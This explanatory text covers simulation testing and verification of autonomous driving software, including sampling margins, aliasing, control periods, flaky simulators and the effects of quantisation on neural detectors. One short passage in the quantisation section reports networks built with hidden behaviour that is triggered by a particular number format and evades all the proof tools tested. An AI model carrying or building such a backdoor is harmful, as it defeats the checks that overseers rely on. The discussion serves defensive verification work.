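The control period determines how long each command stays in force. *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, by Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement, in which the controller reads the sensors, computes a command and holds it constant until the next cycle. If a car starts to skid just after the controller issues a command, that command stays in force for almost a full period.

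### A gap that the log misses

The check interval is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the verdict can be wrong even when everything else in the simulation is correct. Suppose a small object passes a corner of the car at a relative speed of 15 m/s. The gap must be at least 0.8 m, but it shrinks to 0.5 m at the closest point. The test software measures the gap every 0.1 s, and the object moves 1.5 m between measurements, so the software can miss the violation.

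In the worst case, the object passes the closest point midway between two measurements, so at each measurement it is 0.75 m along its path from that point. By Pythagoras, the recorded distance is √(0.5² + 0.75²) = 0.90 m, which is more than 0.8 m, so the run passes. If the measurements fall at random times relative to the closest point, about one such run in six passes wrongly.

If the distance is measured every *T* seconds, no instant is more than *T*/2 seconds from the nearest measurement. At a relative speed of *v* metres per second, the distance can change by at most *vT*/2 metres in that time, so the true minimum can be at most *vT*/2 below the recorded minimum. The tester should therefore require an extra margin of *vT*/2, here 15 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.75 m. The run passes only if the recorded distance never falls below 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55 m.

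This margin also rejects some good runs. If an object passes at 1.2 m, the recorded minimum is at most 1.42 m, so the run fails even though the car kept the rule. If the tester knows that the object moves in a straight line at constant speed, Pythagoras' theorem allows the limit to be lowered to √(0.8² + 0.75²), or about 1.10 m. Measuring more often is usually better. With measurements every 0.01 s, the margin shrinks to 7.5 cm, and the minimum gap recorded in the original run is at most 0.51 m, a clear violation.

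The speed in the formula is the relative speed, so two cars approaching each other, each at 15 m/s, need a margin of 1.5 m at the original interval. Whether measurements miss a violation also depends on the shapes involved. At 15 m/s, the side of a 4 m long car takes 0.27 s to pass a post, long enough for at least two measurements. Violations that fit between measurements therefore mostly involve corners, mirrors and small objects.

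### When samples settle a continuous rule

Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, proved a more general version of the margin rule for formulas with time limits, like those of signal temporal logic. They assume a bound on how far the signal can move in a given time. If the samples meet the formula by a margin (the robustness value) greater than this bound for one full sampling period, the formula also holds in continuous time.

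In the example, a full period corresponds to 1.5 m, so this theorem requires a recorded distance of more than 2.3 m. The margin covers a full period because the theorem establishes that each part of the formula holds for a whole period before and after a sample, which formulas with nested time operators need. For the plain rule "always keep 0.8 m away", a margin covering half a period is enough.

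For the theorem to hold, Fainekos and Pappas also require at least one sample in every time window. Suppose a rule applies only from 1.02 to 1.08 s after braking starts, and the samples fall at 1.0 and 1.1 s. No sample can violate the rule, so the software reports that the run met it. A sampling period below a third of the shortest window is sufficient to prevent this. The run must also last long enough to contain all the windows.

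They then tighten the time limits by one sampling period at each end. With samples every 0.1 s, "braking must start within 0.5 s" becomes "braking must start between 0.1 and 0.4 s". A run that meets the stricter rule with enough margin also meets the original one.

One example is the signal sin *t* + sin 2*t*, sampled every 0.2 s. Whenever the signal reaches 1.5, the rule requires it to drop to −1 or lower between π and 2π seconds later. The signal can't change by more than 3 units per second, or 0.6 between consecutive samples. The robustness value calculated from the samples is 0.74, which is greater than 0.6, so the rule holds at every instant, including between samples.

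A later paper, *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), gives bounds in both directions. If the samples are evenly spaced and the formula's time limits fall on sampling instants, the true robustness value differs from the sampled one by at most the same amount. Testers can then confirm clear failures as well as clear passes. This helps when a rule requires something to happen eventually, because it may have happened between samples. For a plain "always" rule, one recorded violation is enough to confirm a failure.

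Values between the two bounds remain undecided, and the remedy is to sample more often. Fainekos and Pappas acknowledge that a bound on how fast a signal can change may be very conservative, and their examples assume that the simulation is accurate. Their approach suits distances and speeds better than on/off signals such as a detector's decisions, which have no useful bound of this kind.

*MITL Verification Under Timing Uncertainty* (2022) offers an alternative for such signals that doesn't need high-frequency sampling. For each condition in the rule, the tester supplies the intervals in which it certainly held and those in which it may have held. An algorithm combines these to find when the whole rule certainly held and when it may have held. The difference between the two sets of intervals shows how much of the verdict depends on uncertain timing.

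### Aliasing

A brief event between two samples does not appear in the record. A repeating event can appear as a slower pattern. This effect, called aliasing, occurs when the event repeats faster than half the sampling rate.

LED traffic lights are a well-known case. Many of them switch on and off too fast for people to notice, but a camera in daylight may use an exposure shorter than the dark phase, so it can record a lit signal as off. Makers of automotive cameras call this LED flicker, and some offer sensors designed to suppress it.

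Suppose a red light pulses 101 times a second and is lit for 2 ms in each 9.9 ms cycle. The example car's camera takes 20 images a second with an exposure of 1 ms. The light goes through 5.05 cycles between consecutive images, so each exposure falls a twentieth of a cycle further into the light's cycle than the one before. About six images in a row catch some light, and the next 14 show the light as off. The light looks steadily red to a person but blinks once a second in the recording. The car travels 10.5 m during the 14 images in which the light appears off.

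If the light pulsed exactly 100 times a second, every exposure would fall at the same point in the cycle, and the light could appear dark in every image during the approach. An exposure that lasts at least one full cycle always includes a pulse, but it admits more light and blurs moving objects.

A simulator that draws the lamp as constantly lit cannot reproduce any of this, however many scenarios the tester runs. It must model both the pulses and the exposure. Rendering each image as a single instant is also slightly inaccurate, because a real exposure collects light over time.

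Logs can also miss fast repetition. In one run, Tuncali and colleagues found three brake releases in under half a second. To show three releases, a log needs at least six samples, alternating between "pressed" and "released", and to fit into half a second they can be at most 0.1 s apart. A log with samples every 0.2 s could show the same braking as one long, steady application.

### Why the control period changes the controller

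Engineers sometimes test a controller at one sampling period and install it on a computer that runs it at another. The vehicle may then behave differently, even though the controller's formula or network hasn't changed.

Take a simple steering controller that moves the car sideways towards the centre of its lane. Every *T* seconds it measures the offset from the centre, sets a sideways speed of four times the offset per second, and holds that speed until the next cycle. After each cycle, the offset is 1 − 4*T* times what it was before. A car that starts 0.5 m to the left of the centre behaves as follows:

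| Control period | Factor per cycle | Offset after one, two and three cycles | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.8 | 0.40, 0.32, 0.26 m | Smooth return |
| 0.4 s | −0.6 | −0.30, 0.18, −0.11 m | Overshoots, then settles |
| 0.5 s | −1 | −0.50, 0.50, −0.50 m | Swings for ever |
| 0.6 s | −1.4 | −0.70, 0.98, −1.37 m | Swings ever wider |

With a cyclist 0.2 m to the right of the car's intended path, the controller is safe at 0.05 s and causes a collision at 0.4 s, although it is stable at both.

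*Analysis of Real-Time Control Systems using First-Order Continuization* (Gaukler, 2020) describes a way to bound this effect. An engineer treats the controller as continuous and adds a disturbance to account for the outdated command. The disturbance is at most about the control period times the fastest rate at which the ideal command changes. In the example, the ideal command initially changes at 8 m/s per second, so a period of 0.05 s gives a disturbance of at most 0.4 m/s. If the continuous system stays safe under any disturbance up to that size, the real system does too. The approach can also be adapted to uneven periods and skipped cycles.

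Faster control is not always safer. Many controllers have a memory, such as a running total of past errors. If the program adds the current error once per cycle, doubling the cycle rate makes the total grow twice as fast. Gaukler shows that the simple continuous approximation fails for such controllers, because the total would grow infinitely fast as the cycle period approached zero. He proposes a version that interpolates between cycles.

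Ordinary control code often counts cycles too. Zutshi and colleagues describe a thermostat program that runs five times a second. To stop the heater from switching too often, it counts changes of command and, after more than two, holds the previous command. When the room starts at about 69.9 °F, just below a switching point of 70 °F, the heater can stay unresponsive for so long that the temperature falls below 52 °F. Only 45 of 100,000 random simulations revealed the fault. The counter resets after five cycles with the heater on or off, which take 1 s at the tested rate but only 0.1 s at 50 cycles a second, so runs without a failure at one rate are little evidence that the program is safe at the other.

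A learned controller depends on its period in a less visible way. If the training simulator held each command for 0.1 s, the controller's weights fit the resulting motion, and the network has no separate period parameter that developers can change.

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, analysed a neural controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. Earlier work had assumed one command per second, during which the aircraft travels 5 m, but they assumed the opposite extreme, in which the controller acts continuously. They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into cells, replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an allowance for its error, and computed every state the aircraft could reach. A second network stood in for the camera by generating a small image for each position and heading.

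They started from an odd result in earlier studies, where analysts could prove a smaller region safe when the controller ran faster. The analysis adds a small error at every step, and a higher rate means more steps, so the errors accumulate until the proof fails. The smaller region therefore does not show that faster control is more dangerous. The continuous method avoids this build-up, but the real aircraft's computer still works in cycles, so applying the method's result to it requires an allowance like Gaukler's.

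### Timing faults in the simulator

So far each clock has ticked at even intervals. In a simulator that does not wait for the driving software, the intervals vary with how busy the computer is.

Unevenly timed images can corrupt estimates of speed. Suppose tracking software assumes that images arrive every 0.05 s, and one image is lost. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s has moved 14 cm by the next image. The software divides this by 0.05 s and gets 2.8 m/s, twice the true speed, and the car may brake for someone who would have walked clear of its path. Software that uses the time stamp of each image avoids this error.

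A simulator that runs slower than real time, like the golf-cart set-up that lost three seconds in every minute, can also make a car look safer than it is. If simulated time passes at half speed while the driving software uses the computer's own clock, the half second between detection and braking lasts only 0.25 s of simulated time. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian 18.75 m away. The simulated car travels 3.75 m before braking and stops just in time, but the real car travels 7.5 m before braking and hits the pedestrian at 7.5 m/s.

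Fixed stepping, as in CARLA's synchronous mode, prevents both faults because simulated time advances only when the driving software has responded. But the software's computing then takes no simulated time. If the detector needs 0.08 s on the car's own computer, the simulation leaves out 1.2 m of travel. Zutshi and colleagues make the same simplification in their basic model. They consider it reasonable when computing is much faster than the control period and the physical system changes slowly. Otherwise, they recommend running the simulated system for a known computing time before the new command takes effect. Testers can do the same with a measured delay, preferably the longest measured.

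### Identical tests with different verdicts

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often this happens in two widely used driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They generated random scenarios, ran each one ten times and counted those with both passes and failures. They checked up to four requirements: staying in lane, keeping away from vehicles, keeping away from fixed objects, and reaching the destination. The table gives the highest rate of flaky scenarios for any one requirement.

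| Simulator | Driving software | Scenarios | Scenarios with changing verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, a modular system with several networks | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, an end-to-end network | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, in a small town with traffic | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver, on an empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

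These rates are high given that the team ran both simulators in synchronous mode and fixed the random settings it could control, so fixed stepping, though necessary for repeatable tests, is not sufficient. The differences between the rows are harder to interpret. Amini and colleagues suggest that a single end-to-end network reacts more strongly to tiny differences between images, whereas Pylot's conventional controller smooths some of them out. This is plausible, but they tested only one system of each kind. They also conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but each simulator used its own built-in driver, which may be partly responsible.

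Other studies confirm that the problem is common but find very different rates. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive, another open simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports rates of 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. A perfectly repeatable simulator may still be inaccurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that non-determinism makes the reality gap harder to measure but is not part of that gap.

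*Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) attributes the CARLA result of Osikowicz and colleagues to unintended effects such as simulator bugs and the use of a rendering engine. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also found that CARLA runs with identical starting conditions diverged, and names the computer's task scheduling as one source of this variation to control. It proposes measuring how much each road user's path varies between repeated runs, so that testers can decide whether the variation is tolerable for their purpose.

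The system under test can also introduce variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a small wheeled robot whose simulated tests may end differently from run to run because its neural controller's computation time and its message delays vary. In a second case, a lift system, the simulator is deterministic, but the software that assigns lifts uses a randomised search.

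A small difference is enough to change a verdict when a decision is close, for example when the detector's confidence is just above its threshold.

### How repeated runs help

When verdicts vary between repeats of the same scenario, a tester can treat that scenario as having its own probability of failure and apply the formula for clean random runs to the repeats. If the scenario fails in 10% of runs, ten runs will miss the failure 35% of the time, and the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

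When Amini and colleagues ran each scenario once with Pylot, they found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle. Running each scenario ten times raised the number to 66. Two runs are usually too few to show that a scenario's results vary. With CARLA's built-in controller, two runs revealed only 37% of the scenarios whose results varied noticeably over ten runs, and four runs revealed 66%.

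Running every scenario ten times takes ten times as much computation, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the first run whether a scenario is unstable and worth repeating. For Pylot, this required 3,631 simulations, compared with 7,391 under a simpler rule for when to stop repeating, and gave similar results. For BeamNG, it did not reduce the number of simulations.

Repeating a scenario is more useful for checking whether a repair worked than for estimating an overall failure rate. For estimating the rate, 10,000 different scenarios run once each are generally better than 1,000 scenarios run ten times each, because they cover more of the operating conditions. To see why repetition helps in checking a repair, suppose a scenario fails in 30% of runs and engineers retrain the detector. Even if retraining changed nothing, the next run would pass with a probability of 70%,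 but the next nine runs would all pass with a probability of only about 4%.

Testers also have to decide what to do with unstable scenarios. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* discarded them, which makes a data set cleaner but is a poor policy for a safety test. When two members of Amini's team watched videos of 40 unstable scenarios, only one broke the laws of physics, with the streets disappearing beneath the car. In most of the others, the car behaved plausibly but differently from run to run, for example hitting another vehicle in some runs and avoiding it in others. Such scenarios may be the ones in which the car has little safety margin.

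*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each scenario in more than one simulator during a search, to avoid pursuing failures peculiar to one of them. A failure that occurs in multiple simulators is less likely to be an artefact, but one that occurs in a single simulator is harder to interpret, because that simulator may be the only one that models its cause.

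## When the deployed network uses coarser numbers than the tested one

The network installed in a car often differs slightly from the one that was tested. Developers usually train and test on computers that store each weight in 32 or 16 bits. They then convert the weights to fewer bits, often 8-bit integers, because the car's computer has less memory and power. Ten million weights take up 40 MB at 32 bits and 10 MB at 8 bits. This conversion, called quantisation, changes nearly every weight slightly. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, describe it as the standard technique for mobile and embedded devices.

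### How computers store numbers

A floating-point number, like a number in scientific notation, has a sign, a string of digits and an exponent that places the point. The common 32-bit format uses 1 bit for the sign, 23 for the digits and 8 for the exponent. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. It is about 0.0000001 just above 1, and 2 just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 with 32-bit numbers but 1 with 64-bit numbers. The order of operations also affects the result. With 64-bit numbers, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may change the order from run to run.

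A fixed-point number is an integer divided by a fixed power of two. With 8 bits, four of them for the fraction, the values run from −8 to 7.9375 in equal steps of 0.0625. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) explains that using more bits for the fraction gives finer steps but leaves fewer for the range, so a sum is more likely to overflow. When that happens, some hardware stops at the largest value, while other hardware wraps around to the lowest, which turns a strong positive signal into a strong negative one.

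Integer formats are similar, but the step (also called the scale) can be any positive number. It can also differ between parts of the network. The 4-bit network in *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), for example, has a separate scale for each row of weights. To quantise a value *x* with step *s*, a program computes an integer code *q* and later converts it back to an approximate value *x̂*:

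*q* = clip(round(*x* / *s*)) and *x̂* = *q* × *s*

"Clip" means setting any code beyond the largest or smallest available one to that limit. Some formats also add a fixed offset to the code.

Suppose a network's scores lie between −4 and 4, and that in one image "pedestrian" scores 1.25 and "background" scores 1.23. The step between adjacent codes is the width of the range, 8, divided by the number of codes minus one.

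| Bits | Codes | Step | 1.23 becomes | 1.25 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −128 to 127 | 8/255 = 0.031 | Code 39, or 1.224 | Code 40, or 1.255 |
| 4 | −8 to 7 | 8/15 = 0.533 | Code 2, or 1.067 | Code 2, or 1.067 |

"Pedestrian" still has the highest score at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the scores tie, and many programs break ties by taking whichever class comes first in their list. If that class is "background", the network misses the pedestrian.

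The 8-bit result is partly luck, because the scores are only 0.02 apart, less than one step. If the program counted its steps up from −4 instead of from 0, both scores would get code 167. With a randomly placed grid, the two scores would tie 36% of the time at 8 bits and 96% at 4 bits.

### From a rounded weight to a missed pedestrian

Quantisation affects every layer, not only the final scores. For example, a neuron might add up 100 products, with weights between −0.5 and 0.5 and inputs of about 1. At 8 bits the step is 0.0039, so each weight is off by at most 0.002. If all 100 errors have the same sign, the sum can be off by 0.2. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.011. At 4 bits, the worst-case error is 3.3 and the typical error is 0.19.

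The next layer multiplies this error by its own weights and adds new rounding errors. The error may grow or disappear. For example, if a neuron replaces negative sums with zero, it outputs zero whether the sum is −2.0 or −1.9. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) estimates how sensitive each result is to errors, then uses coarse arithmetic where the network will damp them and finer arithmetic elsewhere.

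The error remaining at the detector's output can change whether the detector reports a pedestrian. If it reports pedestrians at a confidence of 0.50 or more, an error of −0.02 doesn't affect a detection at 0.90, but it lowers a confidence of 0.51 to 0.49, and the detector misses the pedestrian. If this happens in the last image that leaves room to stop, the example car brakes one frame late and hits the pedestrian.

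More bits do not always give a better decision. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that 5/16 (0.3125) rounds to 0.5 with one fractional bit, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three. With a threshold of 0.3, rounding to two bits would change the decision, but rounding to one or three bits would not. Testers therefore cannot assume that an 8-bit network is safe just because its 6-bit and 16-bit versions passed.

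### Around the control loop

A control loop can correct rounding errors because it keeps measuring their effects. The steering controller described earlier runs every 0.05 s and reduces the car's offset from the lane centre to 0.8 times its previous value in each cycle. If rounding adds an error of up to 1 cm per cycle, the resulting offset never exceeds 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cm. If the controller can set the sideways speed only in steps of 0.2 m/s, it also has a small dead zone, in which it does not correct offsets below 2.5 cm.

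Errors accumulate when a program adds up rounded values without checking the total against a new measurement. Suppose the car estimates its position by adding the 0.75 m it travels between images, but stores each distance to the nearest 0.2 m. It then adds 0.8 m each time, which is 0.05 m too much. At 20 images per second, the estimate is 1 m too far ahead after one second and 10 m after ten seconds.

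Engineers can calculate a bound on the rounding error in each cycle. For a controller with three state variables and one command, *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) gives a bound of 0.146 for 16-bit floating point and 0.0000174 for 32-bit, which is about 8,400 times smaller. Whether 0.146 is acceptable depends on how the vehicle responds.

### Sensors round as well

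Some rounding happens before the network receives its input. An 8-bit pixel has 256 levels of brightness. Suppose level 255 represents a white surface, and at dusk a dark coat is 1.0% as bright as that surface and the wet road behind it 1.3%. Their levels would be 2.55 and 3.3, which both round to 3, so the coat has no outline in the image. A 12-bit camera would record levels 41 and 53. Many cameras reduce the problem by using more of their levels for dark tones.

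A simulator usually computes brightness in floating point. If the test software passes these values to the detector without rounding them as the camera would, the detector receives contrast that the real image lacks.

Radars sort distances into range bins, which can distort speed estimates. The example car gets 0.75 m closer to a stationary object between images. With 1 m bins, the reported distance falls by 1 m three times out of four and stays the same the fourth time. Software that divides each change by the 0.05 s between images gets either 20 m/s or 0 m/s instead of the true 15 m/s. Averaging over several images solves this but adds some delay.

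### Why equal accuracy can hide different decisions

Teams often judge a quantised network by its average accuracy. Suppose they test the original and the quantised version on the same 10,000 images:

| | Quantised version right | Quantised version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 9,500 | 200 |
| Original wrong | 200 | 100 |

Both versions are right on 97% of the images, but their results differ on 400. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a table of this kind to prove that accuracy cannot guarantee stable behaviour on individual inputs. Accuracy stays the same whenever the coarser version gains as many right answers as it loses, however many answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore proposed counting "flips", the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

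After quantisation, a detector often gains nearly as many pedestrians as it loses. Suppose 3% of the images with a pedestrian have a confidence between 0.45 and 0.55, spread evenly around the threshold of 0.50. Quantisation shifts each confidence by 0.02 on average, up as often as down. The share of images that cross the threshold is then 3% × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.6%. The detector starts missing the pedestrian in half of these images and starts finding one in the other half. The detection rate therefore stays the same, but finding one more pedestrian does not make up for missing another who is directly in front of the car.

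### How often decisions change in current models

Most of the recent measurements concern language models. A company that tests a model at 16 bits and serves it to customers at 4 bits has the same problem as the car maker. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) asked a model with about 7 billion weights 9,000 yes/no questions about objects in pictures. Quantising the weights to 4 bits changed 265 answers (2.9%), but accuracy fell only from 86.07% with 8-bit weights to 85.92% with 4-bit weights, a net loss of about 13 correct answers.

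Quantisation also shifted the scores behind answers that stayed the same. Saha and colleagues compared this shift with the effect of replacing the picture with fixed average values. On average, 4-bit weights moved the scores 7.6% of the way towards that result, and 8-bit weights 0.9%. The pattern disappeared when they used a plain grey image as the replacement, so it is not clear that the quantised model relies less on the picture. The larger shift at 4 bits is informative, but its direction is hard to interpret.

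*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models with the originals. Each copy and its original chose the next token (a word or part of a word) for the same text. The share of choices that changed was close to the "total variation", the amount of probability that compression moves from some tokens to others. If compression moves 2% of the probability, about 2% of the choices change. With 2-bit weights, 94–100% of the choices changed.

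Even the original models had ties like the one between "pedestrian" and "background". Their 16-bit format could only represent scores at values 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. In the median case, the two best tokens had exactly the same score in 1.16% of steps.

Compression that developers regard as almost lossless can still change some of a model's choices. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, that uses 5.7 bits per weight on average. In three examples, it chose the same token as the 16-bit original more than 96% of the time when both were given the same preceding text. Such open-loop comparisons leave out what happens when a model writes freely, where a changed token becomes part of the input for the next one. If 4% of choices changed independently, fewer than 2% of 100-token answers would match the original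 word for word, although many of the differences would be harmless.

Quantisation most often changes a model's outputs where the model was already unsure. In one data set used in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), it changed 10% of high-uncertainty responses, 2% of medium-uncertainty ones and none of the low-uncertainty ones. The rates above therefore do not carry over to a pedestrian detector, whose rate depends on how many pedestrians it only barely detects, and there may be many of those at dusk.

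### What a proof about the original network is worth

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network gives the same answer for every input in a set, but most proof tools treat the network's numbers as exact. Giacobbe and colleagues tested whether such proofs survive quantisation. They trained a network with 890 neurons to read handwritten digits and quantised it to between 6 and 10 bits. For each image, they checked whether changing every pixel by at most one or two of its 256 levels could produce a wrong answer. The table covers the 244 images for which all the analyses finished.

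| Bits | Digits read correctly | Safe in the exact network, unsafe when quantised | Unsafe in the exact network, safe when quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The 6-bit network misread more than a quarter of the digits even without any change to the pixels, and those images account for most of the 25%, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The 10-bit result is more instructive. That network read slightly more digits correctly than the original (94.7%), yet the proof no longer held for one image in 244. Some images were also safe at 7 bits but unsafe at 9 and 10.

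In another experiment, Giacobbe and colleagues quantised a network that predicts students' mathematics scores. Its average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points at every precision. But the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who differed only in gender rose from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits.

A proof can fail even if nobody reduces the number of bits. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran each of two small image classifiers with five standard implementations of the same 32-bit calculation. They dimmed each image until the proof tool only just certified it as safe, then searched the certified set for an image that rounding errors would cause the classifier to mislabel. They found one in 82 of 320 cases. For one classifier, a fast algorithm failed on 25 of 32 images, while another algorithm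 on the same graphics card failed on 6. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary use, but it does show that such a proof may not hold for every implementation.

Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular number format or order of addition. All the proof tools they tested missed it. This matters mainly when a manufacturer installs a network from a supplier it does not trust.

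One remedy is to analyse the quantised network itself, with its exact rounding rules, but this can take hours per image. When Giacobbe and colleagues did it, the median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost nine hours at 10 bits. Testing every input is also infeasible, because changing each of an image's 784 pixels by at most one level allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with 375 digits.

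Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, proved that this kind of exact checking is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to confirm it, but no known method can find one, or rule one out, quickly for all large networks. Checking networks with exact numbers is also NP-complete, so quantisation does not move the problem into a harder class. Other papers often describe quantised networks as harder to check ("PSPACE-hard"). Alsmann and colleagues trace this to a different version of the problem, in which requirements can refer to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the input.

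### Closed-loop guarantees with rounded numbers

A quantised network can keep a car safe without making exactly the same decisions as the original, as long as all its decisions are safe. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) use this idea in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* to extend closed-loop proofs to fixed-point networks.

Their simplest example is a robot that drives towards a wall and chooses a new speed at regular intervals. It may choose any speed that does not take it past the wall before its next choice. With exact numbers, it can never hit the wall. But the rule allows the robot to stop right at the wall, where the only safe speed is zero, and a rounding error that turns zero into 0.001 m/s causes a collision. Braking earlier does not prevent this, because repeated errors can still push the robot forward, so the robot has to be able to reverse.

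Teuber and colleagues first check that the control rule always allows a choice that stays safe despite any error up to a chosen limit. They then prove that the network always makes such a choice. Finally, the program Daisy selects number formats that keep the total rounding error within that limit. The robot could tolerate an error of 0.25 in its speed, so its controller needed at most 17 bits per number instead of 32 and ran in 30 processor cycles instead of 68.

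They also applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The existing rule failed the initial check because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. After they revised the rule, the guarantee held for a network with 256 neurons, however long the car drove. A second network chose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Any error in this network can flip some decisions near a boundary, and the proof showed that the flipped decisions were also safe.

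To get these guarantees with one format for the whole network, both cruise-control networks needed 32 bits and two aircraft collision-avoidance networks needed 42, far more than the 8 bits common in practice. The error bounds assume the worst case, so an 8-bit version may well be safe, but this method would not prove it. The networks are also tiny compared with a pedestrian detector.

### Testing the converted network

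For a large network, testers therefore have to compare the two versions by running them. Engineers call this a back-to-back test. A thorough one could proceed as follows:

1. Fix exactly what will run in the car, including the converted weights, the software that executes them, its settings and the processor. As Jia and Rinard's experiment showed, a different algorithm for the same calculation can change a decision.
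2. Measure the variation that has nothing to do with quantisation. Run the same version again after a restart and with the images grouped differently, and count the changed decisions. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study that attributes to quantisation only the changes in excess of this count.
3. Run both versions on the same inputs, rounded as the real sensors would round them. Compare the scores as well as the decisions, because a shrinking margin is an early warning. If earlier outputs affect later ones, give both versions the same history, so that one early difference does not cause a string of others.
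4. Count lost and gained pedestrians separately for each distance, type of clothing and level of light, and look for losses in consecutive images. The formula for clean random runs gives the number of images needed to show that changed decisions are rare.
5. Search for disagreements. Start with scenes in which the original only just found the pedestrian, and vary them to widen the gap between the two scores. Like a metamorphic test, this search needs no labels.
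6. Repeat the closed-loop scenarios as hardware-in-the-loop tests, with the converted network on the car's own computer. Begin with scenarios that the original passed narrowly and those in which the search found disagreements. Run each several times.

The closed-loop runs show which changed decisions matter. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image at 40 m, the example car takes another 23 images before it reaches the last safe point at 22.5 m. The same miss at 22.5 m causes a collision. Running the tests on the car's computer also matters, because developers often only imitate quantisation on a desktop machine, rounding the weights but doing the arithmetic in a finer format.

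A back-to-back test cannot reveal errors that both versions share, so it supplements the original tests rather than replacing them. The search can also miss disagreements. In the digit experiment, a common search method missed about 10% of the images that exact analysis had found unsafe at 7 bits.

If too many decisions change, engineers can keep the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. They then have to test again, because the effect is hard to predict. Saha and colleagues raised one part of their model at a time from 4 to 8 bits, and the measured error got worse for 13 of the 32 blocks that produce the answer.

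### Aviation rules on converted models

SAE International and EUROCAE are developing an aviation standard for learned components, designated ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning, and they were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), but its *Annual Report 2025* (June 2026) still lists the standard as under development.

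In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation regulator, EASA, treats conversion as a separate step. It asks manufacturers to identify every change they make to a model after training, including quantisation, and to verify that the change has not harmed the properties they established earlier. It also asks them to assess how the computer used for training differs from the one on the aircraft. Back-to-back tests and closed-loop runs on the target computer would supply much of the evidence for these checks.

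## What module and subsystem tests show about the whole system

A back-to-back test can show that a converted detector makes nearly the same decisions as the original, but not whether those decisions are good enough for the car to stop in time. Testing the detector alone only partly answers that question.

### Testing the detector alone

In a module test, testers run the pedestrian detector on labelled images that the developers did not use for training, and measure its detection rate and false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, and the false-alarm rate is the number of boxes without a pedestrian that it draws per image. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises both rates, so testers need both to judge the detector.

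The testers then break the results down by the conditions that matter to the car. Invented detection rates could look like this:

| Distance | Daylight | Dusk |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 99.5% | 98% |
| 20–30 m | 99% | 90% |
| 30–50 m | 97% | 75% |

If each distance band contains the same number of pedestrians, and nine out of ten of them appear in daylight, the overall detection rate is 97.4%. But the example car has to detect the pedestrian by 22.5 m, and in that distance band the detector misses one in ten pedestrians at dusk.

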